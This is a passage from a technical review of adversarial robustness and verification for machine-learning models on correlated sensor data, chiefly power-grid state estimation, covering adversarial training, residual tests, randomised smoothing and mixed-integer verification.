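The penalties appear to work about as well as adversarial training against transferred attacks, but they give no protection against white-box attacks. In these tests, Roth and colleagues kept the penalties weak enough to preserve clean accuracy. With stronger penalties and half the attack budget, both penalised networks kept about 47 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 17 per cent for an undefended network, but their accuracy on clean images fell from 84 to about 80 per cent. Adversarial training did better, with 58 per cent under attack and 82 per cent on clean images.

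On MNIST, both penalties raised white-box accuracy from 45 to about 90 per cent without reducing accuracy on clean digits. They also require little computation, so the plain penalty is a reasonable baseline for a small sensor model with limited computing time. These experiments give little reason to add a covariance unless the defender knows what the perturbations will look like.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

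Adversarial training replaces the linear approximation with an actual search for harmful perturbations. If θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of J(z + δ) ],

where the average runs over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. For a neural network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so each training step takes several gradient steps to raise the loss, returns the perturbation to S whenever it leaves the set, and then updates the weights. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly ten times as long.

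In linear models, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, consider perturbations that satisfy δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where the matrix A gives the shape of the set. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by

ε√(wᵀAw).

The shape therefore determines which weights adversarial training suppresses. An average reading in the two-sensor example has a score of 3.0, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower it by very different amounts depending on the set:

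| Allowed perturbations | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Each sensor changes by up to 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Euclidean length up to 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Mahalanobis length up to 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Both sensors change equally, by up to 0.1 | 0.14 |

Adversarial training with either of the first two sets would greatly reduce the weight on the difference between the sensors, but training with either of the last two probably wouldn't reduce it much.

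For two Gaussian classes, a change of coordinates in the earlier formula for the most robust weights gives

w = (C + τA)⁻¹Δ.

If A is the data covariance C, these weights are a multiple of the ordinary ones, C⁻¹Δ, so adversarial training with a perturbation set shaped by C leaves every decision of the best classifier unchanged, however large the budget. With a Euclidean set, it turns the weights towards the difference between the class means. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result, that robust training on two Gaussian classes can reduce the largest angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the means.

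Tanner and colleagues studied adversarial training when data are limited, as they are in practice. They divided the channels into groups that differed in variance, importance for the task and how far an attacker could change them. Training against attacks on some directions reduced accuracy, but other directions could be protected without this loss. Protecting all directions equally was effective in their model. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) applies a similar analysis to shaped perturbation sets combined with different penalties on the weights.

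Early stopping cannot replace choosing the set. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives an example with two uncorrelated channels of equal variance. The attacker can change the first channel much more than the second, and the first contributes little to the quantity the model estimates. The most robust model gives the first channel almost no weight. But gradient descent from zero increases both weights in proportion to their final values, so it never reaches that solution, no matter when the engineer stops it. The paper proves that the resulting error under attack can be arbitrarily many times the lowest possible error.

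### Choosing the set for correlated channels

Shaped sets have done well outside sensor data. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect malware, bad credit risks and spam. They compared ordinary Euclidean sets with sets shaped by the covariance of the features or by each feature's importance. For a fair comparison, they chose budgets that gave perturbations of about the same average Euclidean length.

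Every shaped set beat the uniform one. On Windows malware, which the networks judged from 2,381 features, the best set based on data alone used the covariance of harmless files. It did almost as well as a set built with expert knowledge, which allowed changes only to the features that the test attacks could affect. These attacks, taken from other researchers, altered the program files themselves while keeping them working. They were not optimised against each defended network, so the results show that training on realistic changes helps against similar changes.

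The success of a data-shaped set here is consistent with the Gaussian calculation, which assumes that the attacker's and defender's sets have the same shape and that training data are unlimited. It also shows that the set should describe what an attacker can do. Someone disguising malware must preserve the program's function, but an intruder who can edit a grid's database can make two neighbouring voltages inconsistent. Training on a Mahalanobis set would leave the model vulnerable to that intruder.

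The studies of physical data described earlier used different kinds of perturbation. Li and colleagues let each voltage change separately, which allows changes that make the readings of neighbouring sensors diverge. Fink and colleagues used perturbations that were mostly common to both monitors, and Bechtle and colleagues used perturbations that left the correlations almost unchanged.

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Bechtle and colleagues. Its attack changes the correlations between features substantially but barely changes the distribution of any single feature. The idea is that networks become more robust if they learn how features are related. The paper tests six networks on data that include particle collisions, weather and human activity. For sensors, this kind of attack represents an intruder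 whose values look normal in each channel but are inconsistent with one another.

Training a network against one set of perturbations can leave it vulnerable to another, as happened with the MNIST networks of Xiao and colleagues. A grid operator who expects both physically consistent and inconsistent falsified measurements should therefore train on both, although this will probably reduce accuracy more than training on only one.

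### Sparse masks for anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector usually trains on normal data only, so it has no labels for an attacker to change. It gives each stretch of data an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score is high. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) adapted adversarial training to detectors that read many sensors over time. Its detector is an autoencoder with a recurrent network, and the anomaly score is the error in reconstructing the readings.

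A second network, the mask generator, plays the attacker. For each time step t it outputs a number Mₜ between 0 and 1, which applies to all the sensors at once. The perturbed reading is

Mₜ × (original reading) + (1 − Mₜ) × (each sensor's mean over the window).

Training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns to raise the anomaly score of normal data while altering as few time steps as possible, and the detector learns to keep the score low on both the original and the altered data. As printed, the formula for the generator's loss penalises large values of M, which would discourage the generator from keeping readings unchanged. A penalty on 1 − M would discourage it from altering them, which matches the description. After training, the engineer discards the generator, so the defence adds no delay in use.

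Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA on ten datasets from TSB-AD, a benchmark for anomaly detection. They scored it with VUS-PR, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds while tolerating small timing errors. ARTA had the best score on seven datasets, though it tied with ordinary principal component analysis on two of them. It averaged 0.40 over all ten. FOLD, a recent competing method based on a model of system stress, averaged almost the same, mostly because it scored 0.82 on one dataset where ARTA scored 0.35.

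Removing parts of the method lowered the average considerably:

| Version | Average VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.40 |
| No penalty on the extent of the mask | 0.30 |
| Generator that does not adapt to the detector | 0.29 |
| No generator | 0.23 |

These scores are for unperturbed test data, so the training evidently improved the detector in general. As in the collimator experiment, the perturbed copies may have helped partly by adding variety to the limited training data.

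The evidence for adversarial robustness is much weaker. Hojjati and Armanfard added several kinds of random noise to three datasets, including extreme values in up to 20 per cent of the readings and noise correlated over time. ARTA's performance fell more slowly than that of three other detectors, but they did not try an attack optimised against the finished detector. They proved a bound on how much small perturbations can change the score, but the bound is small only when most of an input's time steps are masked, and the deployed detector receives unmasked data.

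The training covers only false alarms. An intruder who wants to hide a fault needs to lower the score of abnormal data, and the generator isn't trained to do this. Training a detector to give low scores to altered data could even make faults easier to hide, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The masks also don't address the weakness specific to correlated channels. Because each mask value applies to all the sensors, a perturbed reading is a mixture of the original reading and the mean reading. If the channels are linearly related, the original and mean readings both satisfy those relations, and so does any mixture of the two. The detector is therefore trained on unusual patterns over time but not on readings that break the relations between sensors. Separate masks for each sensor would add such readings, but Hojjati and Armanfard avoided them so that the generator could not simply suppress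 individual sensors.

### Physics-informed training

An engineer can write the known equations relating the channels into the training loss instead of inferring those relations from data. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Without Adversarial Training* for a network that estimates the state of the 118-bus grid. The network takes as input the active and reactive power entering or leaving the grid at each bus. It outputs the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus, along with cleaned-up power values.

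The loss has four terms. Two compare the estimated voltages and angles with the true ones. The other two compare the network's power estimates with the powers calculated from its estimated voltages and angles using the alternating-current equations. These physics terms penalise outputs that contradict one another, but do not directly penalise sensitivity to the input.

The relative weight of the terms matters because their sizes change during training. Falas and colleagues let the network learn the weights. Each term Lₘ enters the loss as

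½ exp(−2sₘ) Lₘ + sₘ,

where sₘ is a trainable number. Raising sₘ reduces the weight of the term, but the added sₘ makes this costly. The sum is smallest when exp(−2sₘ) = 1/Lₘ, so each term's weight tends towards the inverse of its current size, within fixed limits. A further penalty applies if the physics terms have less total weight than the data terms. In training, the physics terms dominated for about the first 20 passes through the data, and the ratio of physics to data weights later settled at about 0.38.

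Falas and colleagues trained the network on 14,822 simulated snapshots of normal operation with measurement noise and no attacks. They tested it on falsified data from three areas of the grid, each with 10 to 16 buses. The simulated attacker knew the grid's layout and electrical parameters and chose power values that would move the apparent voltages and angles as far as possible from their true values. The changes had to satisfy the power equations within the normal residuals, keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, and nearly preserve the flows to the rest of the grid. In a stricter version, the residual at each bus also had to stay close to its original value.

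The next table gives the average absolute error relative to the true state, with equal weight for voltages (in per unit) and angles.

| Network | Standard attack | Stricter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
| Fixed weights, tuned in advance | 0.0064 | 0.0176 |
| Earlier physics-informed network, retrained | 0.0140 | 0.0451 |

Learning the weights reduced the error by 55 per cent overall compared with fixed weights, and it helped in all six combinations of area and attack. A network that kept the final learned weights fixed from the start of training did worse than either approach, so the gain came from changing the weights during training.

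The attacker did not adapt to the defence. The attacks were designed to distort the apparent state of the grid, and they used a model of the grid but not the network's weights, gradients or outputs, so they were not white-box attacks on the estimator. The 55 per cent reduction applies only to attacks of this kind. An intruder who had the network could search the same set of plausible measurements for those that mislead it most, and such an attack could be much more damaging.

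The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the physics terms, because every network used them. The paper does not report errors on clean data, so the network with learned weights may have been a better estimator with or without an attack.

The physics terms alone cannot explain how an estimator resists such attacks. If the falsified powers match another possible state of the grid, an estimator that reports that state satisfies all the equations. To stay near the truth, the network must report a different state from the one its inputs imply. It probably does so because the training snapshots varied little, which favours estimates close to normal operation. This could also make it underestimate a real but unusual change in the grid. One useful control would be an estimator that always outputs the average state, since no attack on the measurements can change its output. Another would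 be to test the network on genuine disturbances as large as the falsified ones.

Other work on physics-informed estimators has used even weaker tests. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) describes its perturbations as emulating false data injection, but they consist of random noise and constant offsets in at most 6 per cent of the measurements. The paper calls the result an upper bound on resilience to adversarial attacks. This is closer to a test for sensor faults, and physics terms may well help with those, because an isolated fault is usually inconsistent with the other channels.

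## Consistency checks and proven bounds

A network that was hard to fool in tests may still receive falsified data, and testing cannot establish its worst-case error. A consistency check examines the sensor readings, regardless of which model uses them. A proven bound is a limit on how much the model's output can change under any perturbation in a stated set.

### The residual test

Grid operators commonly estimate the state by weighted least squares. They look for the state x that minimises

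J(x) = (z₁ − h₁(x))²/σ₁² + … + (zₘ − hₘ(x))²/σₘ²,

where hᵢ(x) is the value that measurement i should have in state x, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its noise. The differences zᵢ − hᵢ(x) are the residuals. For the linear model, the solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σᵢ². Under alternating-current physics, software solves a linear problem of this kind around its latest estimate and repeats until the estimate settles.

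If the noise is Gaussian and nobody has tampered with the readings, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so its mean is m − n. The residual test raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold that clean data would exceed only, say, 1 per cent of the time.

For example, three voltmeters might measure the voltage of one bus, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.001 per unit. The only state variable is the bus voltage, estimated as the average of the three readings. This leaves two degrees of freedom, so the chi-squared threshold at the 1 per cent level is 9.2.

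| Falsification | Readings | Estimate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.010, 1.011, 1.009 | 1.010 | 2 |
| First meter raised by 0.002 | 1.012, 1.011, 1.009 | 1.011 | 4.7 |
| First meter raised by 0.006 | 1.016, 1.011, 1.009 | 1.012 | 26 |
| First two raised by 0.006 | 1.016, 1.017, 1.009 | 1.014 | 38 |
| All three raised by 0.006 | 1.016, 1.017, 1.015 | 1.016 | 2 |

The last row shows that the test cannot detect tampering when the altered set of readings describes another possible state, because the only residual left is the original noise. In the fourth row, the test raises an alarm, but the third meter has the largest residual even though its reading was not altered. An operator who discards the reading with the largest residual would therefore keep the two false ones.

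Small inconsistencies can also go undetected. An off-manifold perturbation raises the average of J by the square of its length in noise standard deviations. On the 14-bus grid, the average without a perturbation is 45 and the threshold is 70, so a perturbation of length 5 goes undetected about half the time. Spread evenly over all the channels, it changes each by about 0.6 noise standard deviations. The corresponding figure for the 118-bus grid is 0.3, so the larger number of redundant measurements reduces how much each channel can change undetected.

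The estimate can also serve as the network's input. This removes off-manifold perturbations, as projection onto the high-variance principal components does. Unlike the projection, it keeps every direction in which the state can vary, including low-variance ones such as the difference between two neighbouring voltage angles.

### Consistent and over-consistent falsification

Hoque and colleagues tested the limit on a full alternating-current estimator. They falsified readings from the 14-bus grid to shift one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees. J averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack, which triggered no alarm. On the 118-bus grid, J stayed at 417, below the threshold of 539, which agrees with the flag rates in Islam and Shihavuddin's benchmark.

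Such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the grid. Changes designed with the linear model leave a residual under alternating-current physics. In the simulations, J fell below the threshold only when the attacker knew at least about half of the grid's layout. An attacker with partial knowledge who changed many readings but made them only partly consistent was easier to detect than one who crudely altered a single line's reading.

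Some attacks can be detected because their measurements agree too well. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) examines attacks in which neural networks generate false measurements with less noise than real ones. A two-sided residual test, which also raises an alarm when J is unusually small, detected one such attack on the 14-bus grid 70 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the noise, with false alarms on 4 to 6 per cent of normal snapshots. In the three-voltmeter example, identical readings would give J = 0, while clean data give J below 0.02 only 1 per cent of the time.

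Classifiers trained on examples of these attacks also did better with residuals, reaching F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.87 to 0.96, compared with 0.54 to 0.88 with raw measurements. General anomaly detectors trained only on normal residuals caught at most 6 per cent of the attacks, about their false-alarm rate, presumably because very small residuals lie in the middle of the normal range. The two-sided test takes little computation and is worth adding, but an attacker can defeat it by keeping the original noise, as the attack by Hoque and colleagues does.

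### What independent measurements add

A meter protects the others only if the attacker cannot falsify it too. Suppose that some measurements are secure, and let Hₛ contain their rows of H. A falsification Hc leaves no residual only if

Hₛc = 0,

because the secure readings must stay as they are. Each secure measurement whose row is not a combination of the others removes one dimension from the attacker's choices. On the 14-bus grid, ten such measurements leave 17 of the 27 dimensions, and 27 leave none.

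Noise weakens this protection slightly. If the third voltmeter is secure and the attacker raises the other two by 0.002, J is 8.7 and the change passes the check. The operator also needs to know which meter is secure. The fourth row of the table shows what can happen if the operator does not. Adding more meters to a data network that the attacker already controls increases redundancy but does not stop a consistent attack.

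Network traffic is another source of evidence. Hoque and colleagues trained detectors for the 14-bus grid on simulated traffic features, on physical residuals, and on both, and set each to a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent. The table gives the share of attacks each detected.

| Evidence | Tampering with messages | Inconsistent values | Consistent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
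| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Recorded traffic from control systems showed a similar but less clear pattern. A detector that used only message headers and timing caught 87 to 98 per cent of replayed or blocked messages, but just 11 to 35 per cent of attacks that altered the reported values. A better classifier using the same features could not detect a falsified voltage, because those features do not include the voltage.

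### How far training restores a detector

The random forest's macro-F1 fell from 0.96 under shuffling to 0.88 on later data, a typical drop among the models that Hoque and colleagues tested. Gradient boosting fell from 0.95 to 0.89, a neural network that processed one window at a time from 0.91 to 0.86, and logistic regression from 0.86 to 0.79. A neural network that processed five consecutive windows scored highest under shuffling, at 0.99, but fell to 0.87 on later data.

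Adversarial training recovered part of what the attacks took away:

| Attack on the random forest | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Transferred from a neural network | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive, electrical features only | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive, electrical and traffic features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

These scores start from the clean score of 0.96, so they probably overstate how well a detector would perform on later data. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, raised the score under the adaptive attack on electrical features to 0.80, but it also raised false alarms to 9.1 per cent of normal windows. With a window every half second, that is a false alarm every five or six seconds, which is too frequent for any control room to use.

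Adversarial training was less effective against physically consistent attacks on the simulated 14-bus grid. In the version where some lines had no meters, adding consistent attacks to the training data raised the share of falsified readings detected from 26 to 53 per cent, but lowered the macro-F1 on clean data from 0.89 to 0.84.

The forest could also flag doubtful windows for a second check. On clean data, the least confident 20 per cent of windows contained 88 per cent of its errors, and its macro-F1 on the rest was 0.993. With half-second windows, that would mean one flag every 2.5 seconds on average, too many for an analyst to review, so the second check would have to be automatic.

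### Tests over time and against normal states

Consistent readings can still describe a grid state that is unlikely to follow the previous one, or one that rarely occurs. Hoque and colleagues built a test for each case and applied both to the stream of estimated states.

The test over time predicts the next value of one voltage angle by extending its recent trend. It adds up the prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. An attacker can evade it by introducing the false change slowly, because the forecast then adapts to the falsified trend.

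The test against normal states applies principal component analysis to estimates from normal operation and keeps a few components. It then measures how far each new estimate lies from the space those components span, and again keeps a running total. The speed of the change matters much less in this test because the distance depends on how far the state has moved.

The researchers shifted one angle at several speeds, with 50 trials at each, and set both tests to a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table gives detection rates.

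| Change per time step | 14-bus, over time | 14-bus, normal states | 118-bus, over time | 118-bus, normal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

On the larger grid, the normal-state test raised false alarms on 1.1 per cent of clean streams, compared with 6.7 per cent for the test over time, so its advantage there did not come from extra false alarms. Combining the two tests gave 0.40 at the slowest speed, slightly worse than the normal-state test alone.

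The figure of 0.48 is less alarming than it looks because each stream on the 118-bus grid lasted only 40 steps, which limited the false change to 0.8° at 0.02° per step. If the attacker had continued, the distance from normal states would have kept growing and the test would probably have caught it. The test over time may never catch a slow change, because its forecast can follow the change indefinitely.

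The number of components has to be chosen sensibly. Hoque and colleagues chose it by cross-validation on normal data, which gave 6 of 27 components on the small grid and 8 of 235 on the large one. A rule that kept 99.9 per cent of the variance would have kept 165 on the large grid and made the test badly calibrated. On the small grid, any number from 4 to 20 worked about equally well against slow changes, but with all 27, nothing lies outside the components and the test cannot detect anything.

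All these attacks shifted a single angle, which is easy to spot because angles normally move together. On average, 88 per cent of the squared size of such a shift, in standardised units, lies outside the six normal components. An attacker who moved many angles in a normal pattern could stay inside those components, but nobody tested that attack here. The loads were also synthetic. On a real grid, a storm or an unusual outage could produce a genuine state unlike any used to build the test, and the resulting alarm would look the same as one caused by falsified data.

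### Randomised smoothing

The checks so far leave the network's own response unlimited. Randomised smoothing can prove a limit for any classifier, including one too large to analyse directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input channel many times, classify each noisy copy and return the commonest answer. If the commonest class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

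R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give class A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input. If the shift is shorter than that distance, more than half of the cloud stays on the class A side. Since this worst classifier could be the actual one, nobody can prove a larger region from the vote shares alone.

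With σ = 0.3 and 95 per cent of the votes, R is 0.49. If an attacker changes every channel equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.06 standard deviations per channel on the 14-bus grid and 0.02 on the 118-bus grid. The vote shares are estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. If a thousand noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which limits R to about 2.5σ.

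More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained a clean accuracy of 67 per cent with σ = 0.25, and could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44 per cent, and they could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 3 for 12 per cent of images.

### Why equal noise suits correlated channels badly

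In the earlier example of two sensors with a correlation of 0.99, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the difference has one of 0.1. Noise of 0.3 in each sensor is small compared with the normal variation of the sum but three times that of the difference, so it obscures the difference, which is the better of the two pieces of evidence.

The cost can be calculated exactly. Training the best linear classifier on the noisy readings replaces the covariance C with C + σ²I, so its weights become

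w = (C + σ²I)⁻¹Δ.

This is the earlier formula for the most robust weights, with σ² in place of τ. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's predictions. Noise of 0.3 therefore gives the same classifier as optimal robust training for a Euclidean budget of 0.1, and the error on clean readings rises from 11 to 20 per cent.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extended the guarantee to unequal and correlated noise. If an invertible matrix A multiplies the noise, the guarantee covers every perturbation δ with

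‖A⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R,

where R is the radius that the usual formula gives for the new vote shares. The guaranteed region for a Euclidean norm becomes an ellipsoid. If the noise has the same shape as the data covariance, the region is a limit on Mahalanobis length.

For the two sensors, noise of this shape does not change the direction of the weights, so it does not reduce accuracy. On an average reading, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 1.2 when both sensors move together, but only 0.09 each when they move in opposite directions. As with adversarial training on a Mahalanobis set, an intruder who can push the sensors apart needs as little effort as before.

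In their experiments, Hong and colleagues used independent noise with a separate level for each pixel, because a full covariance matrix for ImageNet's 150,528 inputs would be impractically large. Independent noise would not help with correlated sensors, because it adds the same variance to the difference between two sensors as to their sum, whatever the two levels are. But a full covariance matrix is feasible for instruments, since a grid with 700 measurements needs only 490,000 entries.

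In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) keep only the leading principal components and add noise to those. The guaranteed region is a cylinder, which limits changes along the kept components and allows changes of any size along the discarded ones. Its volume is many orders of magnitude larger than that of an ordinary ball, but this overstates the improvement because most of the volume comes from directions that the classifier ignores. The guarantee is useful against off-manifold attacks, but like any projection, the method loses whatever information the discarded components carry.

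Applications to instruments have mostly kept the simple version of smoothing, which adds equal noise to every channel. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), for instance, applies it to a classifier that identifies gases from laser measurements.

### Verification by mixed-integer programming

For a small ReLU network, a solver can find the exact worst case. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this for their classifiers of grid operating points. Suppose that a ReLU has input a and output h, and that a always lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. One variable r, which must be 0 or 1, describes the unit exactly:

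h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·r, h ≤ a − l(1 − r).

These conditions force h to be 0 if r is 0 and to equal a if r is 1. All the other operations in the network are linear, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, for which mature solvers exist.

The solver then searches every input within the perturbation budget for the smallest margin between the current class and the other one. If that minimum is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The solver can instead look for the smallest budget at which the class changes.

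Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no choice to the search, so the difficulty can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis made the search easier by setting 80 per cent of the weights to zero and retraining.

| Grid | Inputs | Hidden units | Accuracy of sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 4 | 3 × 50 | 97.8% |
| 14-bus | 4 | 3 × 50 | 99.8% |
| 162-bus, linear physics | 17 | 4 × 100 | 99.7% |
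| 162-bus, alternating-current physics | 29 | 3 × 100 | 90.5% |

On the 9-bus grid, sparsity reduced accuracy by half a percentage point and cut the average solving time from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds per operating point. On the 162-bus grid with linear physics, the solver found no answer for the dense network in 50 minutes, but found one for the sparse network in 22 seconds.

Starting from zero generation, the solver proved that the network outputs "unsafe" as long as every input stays below 65.2 per cent of its range. The true limit is 66.2 per cent. The proof assumed that generation matches demand within the limits of the one generator that balances the grid. Without that condition, the solver could prove only 59.4 per cent, because it also had to cover impossible inputs. For correlated sensors under the linear measurement model, an engineer could similarly restrict the search to perturbations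 of the form Hc and prove a bound for consistent changes alone.

A network's answer can be proven to stay the same across a region and still be wrong. On the 9-bus grid, the region in which the sparse network provably answers "safe" is slightly larger than the region that is actually safe. In the 29-input model, the solver also found true adversarial examples for 4.2 per cent of test points with changes of 0.1 per cent of each input's range, and for 31.6 per cent with changes of 1 per cent.

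Adversarial examples can be used to improve the network. For the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them to the training data. Accuracy on test data rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent, and the share of test points with an adversarial example within 10 per cent of the input range fell from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent. Both measures improved probably because the examples filled gaps in the training data near the safety limit.

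### Interval bounds and a fuel-injection sensor

Interval arithmetic gives a faster but looser bound. It computes a lower and upper bound on each unit from the bounds on the previous layer. If two inputs z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 2.5. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used such intervals as the solver's bounds l and u.

Interval arithmetic ignores relations between units. Suppose two units carry the same voltage, between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Networks that compare correlated channels depend on such cancellations, so their interval bounds can be very loose.

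Tighter output intervals are possible for small networks. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that uses a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another to estimate how much fuel an engine has received. The network has only 32 hidden units because it must run on an engine controller. Based on observed noise, the researchers let each reading in the series change by 1 per cent of the sensor's range, and the single reading by 0.1 per cent.

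The method replaces each uncertain ReLU with a simpler convex region and uses optimisation duality to calculate a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the output. If the true value is y, the squared error cannot exceed the larger of (ℓ − y)² and (u − y)². Training on this bound instead of the ordinary error narrows the interval between ℓ and u. After this training, a mixed-integer solver found the exact worst case for all 1,000 test examples in 15 to 20 minutes.

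| Training | Error on clean data | Random noise | Gradient attack | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| On the proven bound | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |

Errors are relative to the true quantity and averaged over the test data. Training on the bound cut the worst-case error by almost two thirds but raised the error on clean data by about four percentage points. The gradient attack came close to the proven maximum in every row, so an attack test would have been reliable here, though only the proof could establish that.

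Wong and colleagues limited the increase in clean error by applying the robust loss only to the top 40 per cent of the output range, where the engine receives a lot of fuel and errors matter most. Within that range, the proven worst-case error fell from 17.8 per cent under ordinary training to 10.7 per cent, while the clean error rose only from 2.7 to 3 per cent. The overall worst-case error remained high, at 35.6 per cent.

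### Larger networks since 2025

Exact solvers do not scale to large grids, and recent work uses better approximations. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the cheapest safe operating point from the demand at every bus, on grids with 57 to 793 buses. They bounded the networks' outputs with CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Because the lines remain functions of the inputs, CROWN can preserve many cancellations that interval arithmetic misses. The bounds are also differentiable, so they added the worst possible violation of the grid's limits to the training loss. After training, they tightened the bounds by splitting the problem into smaller cases.

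On the 793-bus grid, the ordinary network that predicts all the voltages broke a voltage limit by at most 0.01 per unit in 5,000 test cases, but the proven upper bound on its violations was 53 per unit. Training on the bounds reduced this to 0.35 per unit. On the 57-bus grid, this training eliminated violations of the line limits for any demand between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal.

A bound of 53 times the nominal voltage mostly reflects the looseness of the method, and the network's true worst case could be far smaller. Even 0.35 per unit is several times the width of a normal voltage band, so the verified limits for these networks are not yet safe. Training took 42 per cent longer on the largest grid, and the predicted voltages matched demand at individual buses less well. The match fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power.

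Interval methods are also used outside neural networks. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies them directly to the grid's optimisation problem, using graphics processors.

### What a guarantee covers

Every guarantee described here applies only to a stated set of perturbations. The fuel sensor's bound covers reading errors of up to 1 per cent around the 1,000 test examples, so it does not cover a sensor that has drifted by 2 per cent. The bounds of Giraud and colleagues cover a whole range of demand, but only for the grid as modelled. If a line goes out of service, the equations change and the proof no longer applies.

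A larger guaranteed region is not always better. The right answer changes at the safety limit, so a correct classifier can have only a very small guaranteed region close to it.

The residual test can supply part of the perturbation set. On the 14-bus grid, any reading that passes with J at or below 70 lies within √70, or 8.4, noise standard deviations of the measurements implied by the estimated state. If the noise in each channel has a standard deviation of 0.02 in standardized units, that is a Euclidean distance of 0.17. A network with a proven radius above 0.17 around those implied measurements gives the same answer for every off-manifold change that passes the test. The test does not limit the consistent part of a falsification, because J does not depend on it. Restricting that part requires secure meters, a test against normal states or some other outside evidence.
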